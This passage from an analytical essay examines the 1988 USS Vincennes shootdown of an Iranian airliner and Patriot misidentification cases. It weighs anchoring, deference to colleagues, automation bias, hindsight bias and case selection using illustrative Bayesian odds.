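### What the later evidence should have done

More evidence arrived over the next three minutes. The table gives each item an invented but plausible weight.

| Later evidence | Effect on the odds of an F-14 | Reason |
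|---|---|---|
| A second query drew only Mode III | Divide by 5 | An F-14 that had just answered in Mode II would usually do so again |
| The aircraft climbed steadily | Divide by 4 | A departing airliner climbs, and an attacker usually would not keep climbing |
| The ships detected no fighter radar | Divide by 2 | An F-14 can fly with its radar off, but often would not |
| Nobody answered the warnings | Multiply by 2 | An attacker would stay silent, and an airline crew might not be listening |

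Together, the second query and the climb divide the odds of an F-14 by 20. If the reply may have been stray and the starting odds were even, the chance of an F-14 should have fallen from 83 per cent to 50 after the second query and to 20 after the climb. The missing radar signals and the unanswered warnings then cancel out. The climb should have reversed the label, but Rogers received a report that the aircraft was descending.

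The same calculation applies to his own position. He had heard that the Mode II code was Iranian military and had no reason to think it came from another aircraft. As far as the record shows, nobody told him about the second query. If a climb divides the odds by four, a reported dive might reasonably multiply them by four.

| Evidence used | Chance of an F-14, starting from ten flights to one patrol | Starting from even odds |
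|---|---|---|
| All the accurate evidence, with a possibly stray reply | 2 per cent | 20 per cent |
| All the accurate evidence, with the reply certainly from this aircraft | 33 per cent | 83 per cent |
| The reports that reached Rogers | 98 per cent | Over 99 per cent |

On these figures, Rogers did not need to anchor to believe he was facing an F-14. He also gave weight to contrary evidence when he held his fire at 20 miles because the electronic evidence did not match.

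The coordinator is a better candidate for anchoring, because he kept calling the track an F-14 after seeing the result of the second query. But he could reasonably have done so if he believed that the Mode II reply had come from this aircraft. With even odds as the starting point, the second query should then have lowered his estimate that the track was an F-14 only from 99 to 95 per cent. His mistake was not passing on the result, which might have made others ask where the reply had come from.

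Multiplying the weights also overstates the strength of the later evidence, because the signs are not independent. An attacker posing as an airliner would climb, send only Mode III and keep his radar off as parts of one plan. Commanders in the Gulf had warned of this kind of deception, and a captain who took the warning seriously had reason to revise his estimate less than the table suggests.

A high chance that the aircraft was an F-14 also did not mean an equally high chance that it would attack. F-14s had patrolled from Bandar Abbas for eight days running without attacking a ship. The last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping was on 2 February, when two F-4s fired missiles at a Liberian tanker. The gunfight made an attack more likely than on an ordinary day, but Rogers still had to judge what the aircraft would do, and the false report that it was diving bore most directly on that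 judgement.

### Trusting a machine or a colleague

Rogers's inference was sound only if he was right to trust the reports. Crowe thought he was, because nobody can check every piece of data in the heat of battle and a captain has to rely on his team. But Crowe also wrote in the same endorsement that Golf Whiskey or the anti-air warfare coordinator should confirm important reports, "particularly ones that change conditions just as the Captain is approaching the firing point". He gave a descending altitude as his example.

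The two statements are compatible if the duty to check falls on the captain's advisers. Golf Whiskey could check by glancing at the console in front of him, and a mistake could kill an airliner's passengers or his own crew, so trusting a colleague was a poor choice even if that colleague was usually right. Deference explains his case better than anchoring does, because he said that he had reacted to people and not to data.

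The same reasoning applies to trust in a Patriot battery. At the Defense Science Board's ratio of 4,000 friendly objects to one enemy, a missile symbol would have to be 4,000 times as likely to appear for a real missile as for a friendly aircraft before the object was even as likely as not to be a missile. This is a rough guide, because crews had other information about when Iraq was firing. But a crew could not have made even a rough estimate without knowing how often the software was wrong.

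The operators had been taught only to trust the machine's symbols. An operator who believes that a missile symbol is never wrong will conclude that he is looking at a missile, however unlikely one was beforehand. His reasoning may be faultless, but it starts from a false belief about the machine.

Automation bias and reasonable inference are therefore hard to separate in the Patriot cases. Failing to query the system was a lapse if the operator had time and knew how, but he had little reason to think of checking if the Army had never shown him a false track.

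### Would "assumed hostile" have led to the same shot?

Crowe doubted that the F-14 label had mattered. Without it, he wrote, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", his wording for the standing order's "unknown assumed enemy". A captain had to treat a possible enemy as he would treat an F-14, and Crowe thought it "unlikely that the CIC [combat information center] Team would have proceeded any differently" in the time available.

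The reasons Rogers gave for firing partly support this. Only four of the sixteen indicators he recalled concerned F-14s: their move to Bandar Abbas, the Mode II code, their ability to fly with radar off and their ability to attack ships. Without those four, he would still have faced an aircraft that was heading for his ship during a gunfight and not answering warnings.

However, crews did not normally fire at a track because it was "assumed enemy". The standing order gave that label to every track from Iran. US ships had challenged 125 Iranian military aircraft in the preceding month, and the investigators mention no missile fired at any of them. On 3 July the Iranian P-3 carried the same label, and the *Vincennes* crew accepted its answer and left it alone. These cases don't fully test Crowe's claim, because the P-3 answered and crews challenged most of the other aircraft on days without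 a gunfight.

The label also affected people outside the ship. Rear Admiral Less agreed to the engagement, and his first reason was that the *Vincennes* had identified an F-14. If Golf Whiskey had asked to fire on an unidentified aircraft from a joint civil and military airport, Less would have had more reason to ask what else it could be. Crist, too, thought the announcement had turned an uncertain contact into a "positive, authoritative identification".

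Fogarty considered a similar case and came to a different view. He wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's command and decision system for tactical information, he "might not have engaged". That system held no Mode II reply for the airliner, so Rogers would not have seen the evidence for an F-14. But he would also have seen that the aircraft was climbing, whereas Crowe had considered only what would have happened without the F-14 label.

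Crowe's claim depends on why the crew reported a dive. If they reported it because they believed the aircraft was a fighter, Rogers would probably have heard that an unknown aircraft was climbing had it not been labelled a fighter. If the coordinator had confused range with altitude, or somebody had read out another aircraft's figures, Rogers could have received the false report even without that label. The evidence on the altitude reports does not show which explanation is right, and Crowe gave no reason for choosing the second.

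But if he was right, a label still mattered. The standing order had made the airliner an assumed enemy before anyone looked at its transponder code, and Crowe argues that this was enough.

### How much can USS *Sides* prove?

The crew of USS *Sides* tracked the same aircraft and did not fire, which makes them the closest thing to a comparison group. At about 0648Z they reported over the data link that they had weapons on the target, and their missile radar locked on. They then heard the *Vincennes* crew call it an F-14, but their captain, Carlson, still judged that it was not a threat.

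This shows that a crew could hear the label and not act on it. It is weaker evidence that the *Vincennes* crew were biased, because the *Sides* crew had different evidence, which included no Mode II reply. With the weights used above, a crew that started from even odds and knew only of the climb, the missing radar signals and the unanswered warnings should have put the chance of an F-14 at 20 per cent. Such a crew would have reached a better answer than the *Vincennes* crew without reasoning any better.

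Carlson was also judging the danger to his own ship. Two of his reasons for calm, how far away the aircraft would pass and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships, would have applied even if the aircraft had been an F-14. The two operators who took it for a regular airline flight are better evidence about its identity.

His crew was also under less pressure, because it wasn't fighting gunboats and didn't have to decide within a minute whether to fire. A fair test would need several crews in each position, some with the label and some without, but there was only one crew in each. The third American ship nearby, USS *Elmer Montgomery*, never picked up the aircraft on radar.

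The *Sides* men also gave evidence after learning that the aircraft was an airliner. Someone who had half suspected a commercial flight at 0651Z could easily have remembered being sure of it a week later.

### Hindsight and the cases nobody investigated

Hindsight bias is people's tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after they learn it. Readers who know that 290 people died on an airliner pick out the climb, the Mode III code and the timetable, but if an F-14 had sunk the ship, they would pick out the Mode II code, the holiday warning and the unanswered calls instead.

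The usual correction is to ask what made sense to people given what they knew at the time. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, call this "local rationality". One of their early examples is the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne, who dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook in 1796 because their observations did not match. Another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic causes of such discrepancies.

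Hawley made a similar argument about the F/A-18. He called the Army board's finding against the tactical director "an obvious example of hindsight bias" and thought the general officer reprimand it recommended was unwarranted. He has a point, since the director had less than ten seconds and every Patriot unit in contact with him was reporting a missile. But the risk of hindsight bias is a reason to check the finding, and doesn't show that it was wrong. If the target's evasive turns were visible on the director's screen, he had that evidence at the time.

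Hawley's own warning is harder to dismiss as hindsight, because he wrote it in 1992, eleven years before the war. A member of the Army's investigating team later told him that his paper, on the dangers of automated air-defence command, had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. But a correct forecast that crews will eventually trust a machine too much does not by itself show that a particular operator should have known better.

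The odds worked out above are also affected by hindsight. A stray reply looks likely partly because of what investigators later learned about the atmosphere and the range gate, and the supervisor did not have that analysis. A fair weight for the reply as he saw it is somewhere between 5 and 100, and how careless the label looks depends on where in that range the weight falls.

Case selection is a separate problem. Investigators study tracks that crews mislabelled and fired on, but seldom those that crews mislabelled and then corrected, because no shootdown followed. Suppose crews made 100 wrong first labels in one year and four in another, and failed to correct three each year. The inquiries would cover three shootdowns from each year, but crews would have kept a wrong label 3 per cent of the time in the first year and 75 per cent in the second.

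Civil aviation has the same difficulty. Orasanu and Martin, two NASA researchers, report that US accident investigators examined 37 accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause and found that tactical decision errors had contributed to 25. This does not show how often such errors lead to accidents, because the sample leaves out flights that landed safely after one.

Klein, drawing on the psychologist Lola Lopes, made a similar complaint about laboratory studies of bias. To test whether people judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind, researchers asked whether letters such as R appear more often in the first or the third position of a word. Lopes pointed out that 12 of the 20 consonants are more common in first position, but the researchers had used only consonants that are more common in third, for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer. The test therefore showed how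 people judge frequency, but not how often they get it wrong.

Even the correct identification on the *Sides* is on record only because two operators were asked about it after the *Vincennes* shot the airliner down. To estimate how often a first label misleads a crew, researchers would have to follow every track that ships labelled over some period, including on quiet days, and find out afterwards what each aircraft had been.
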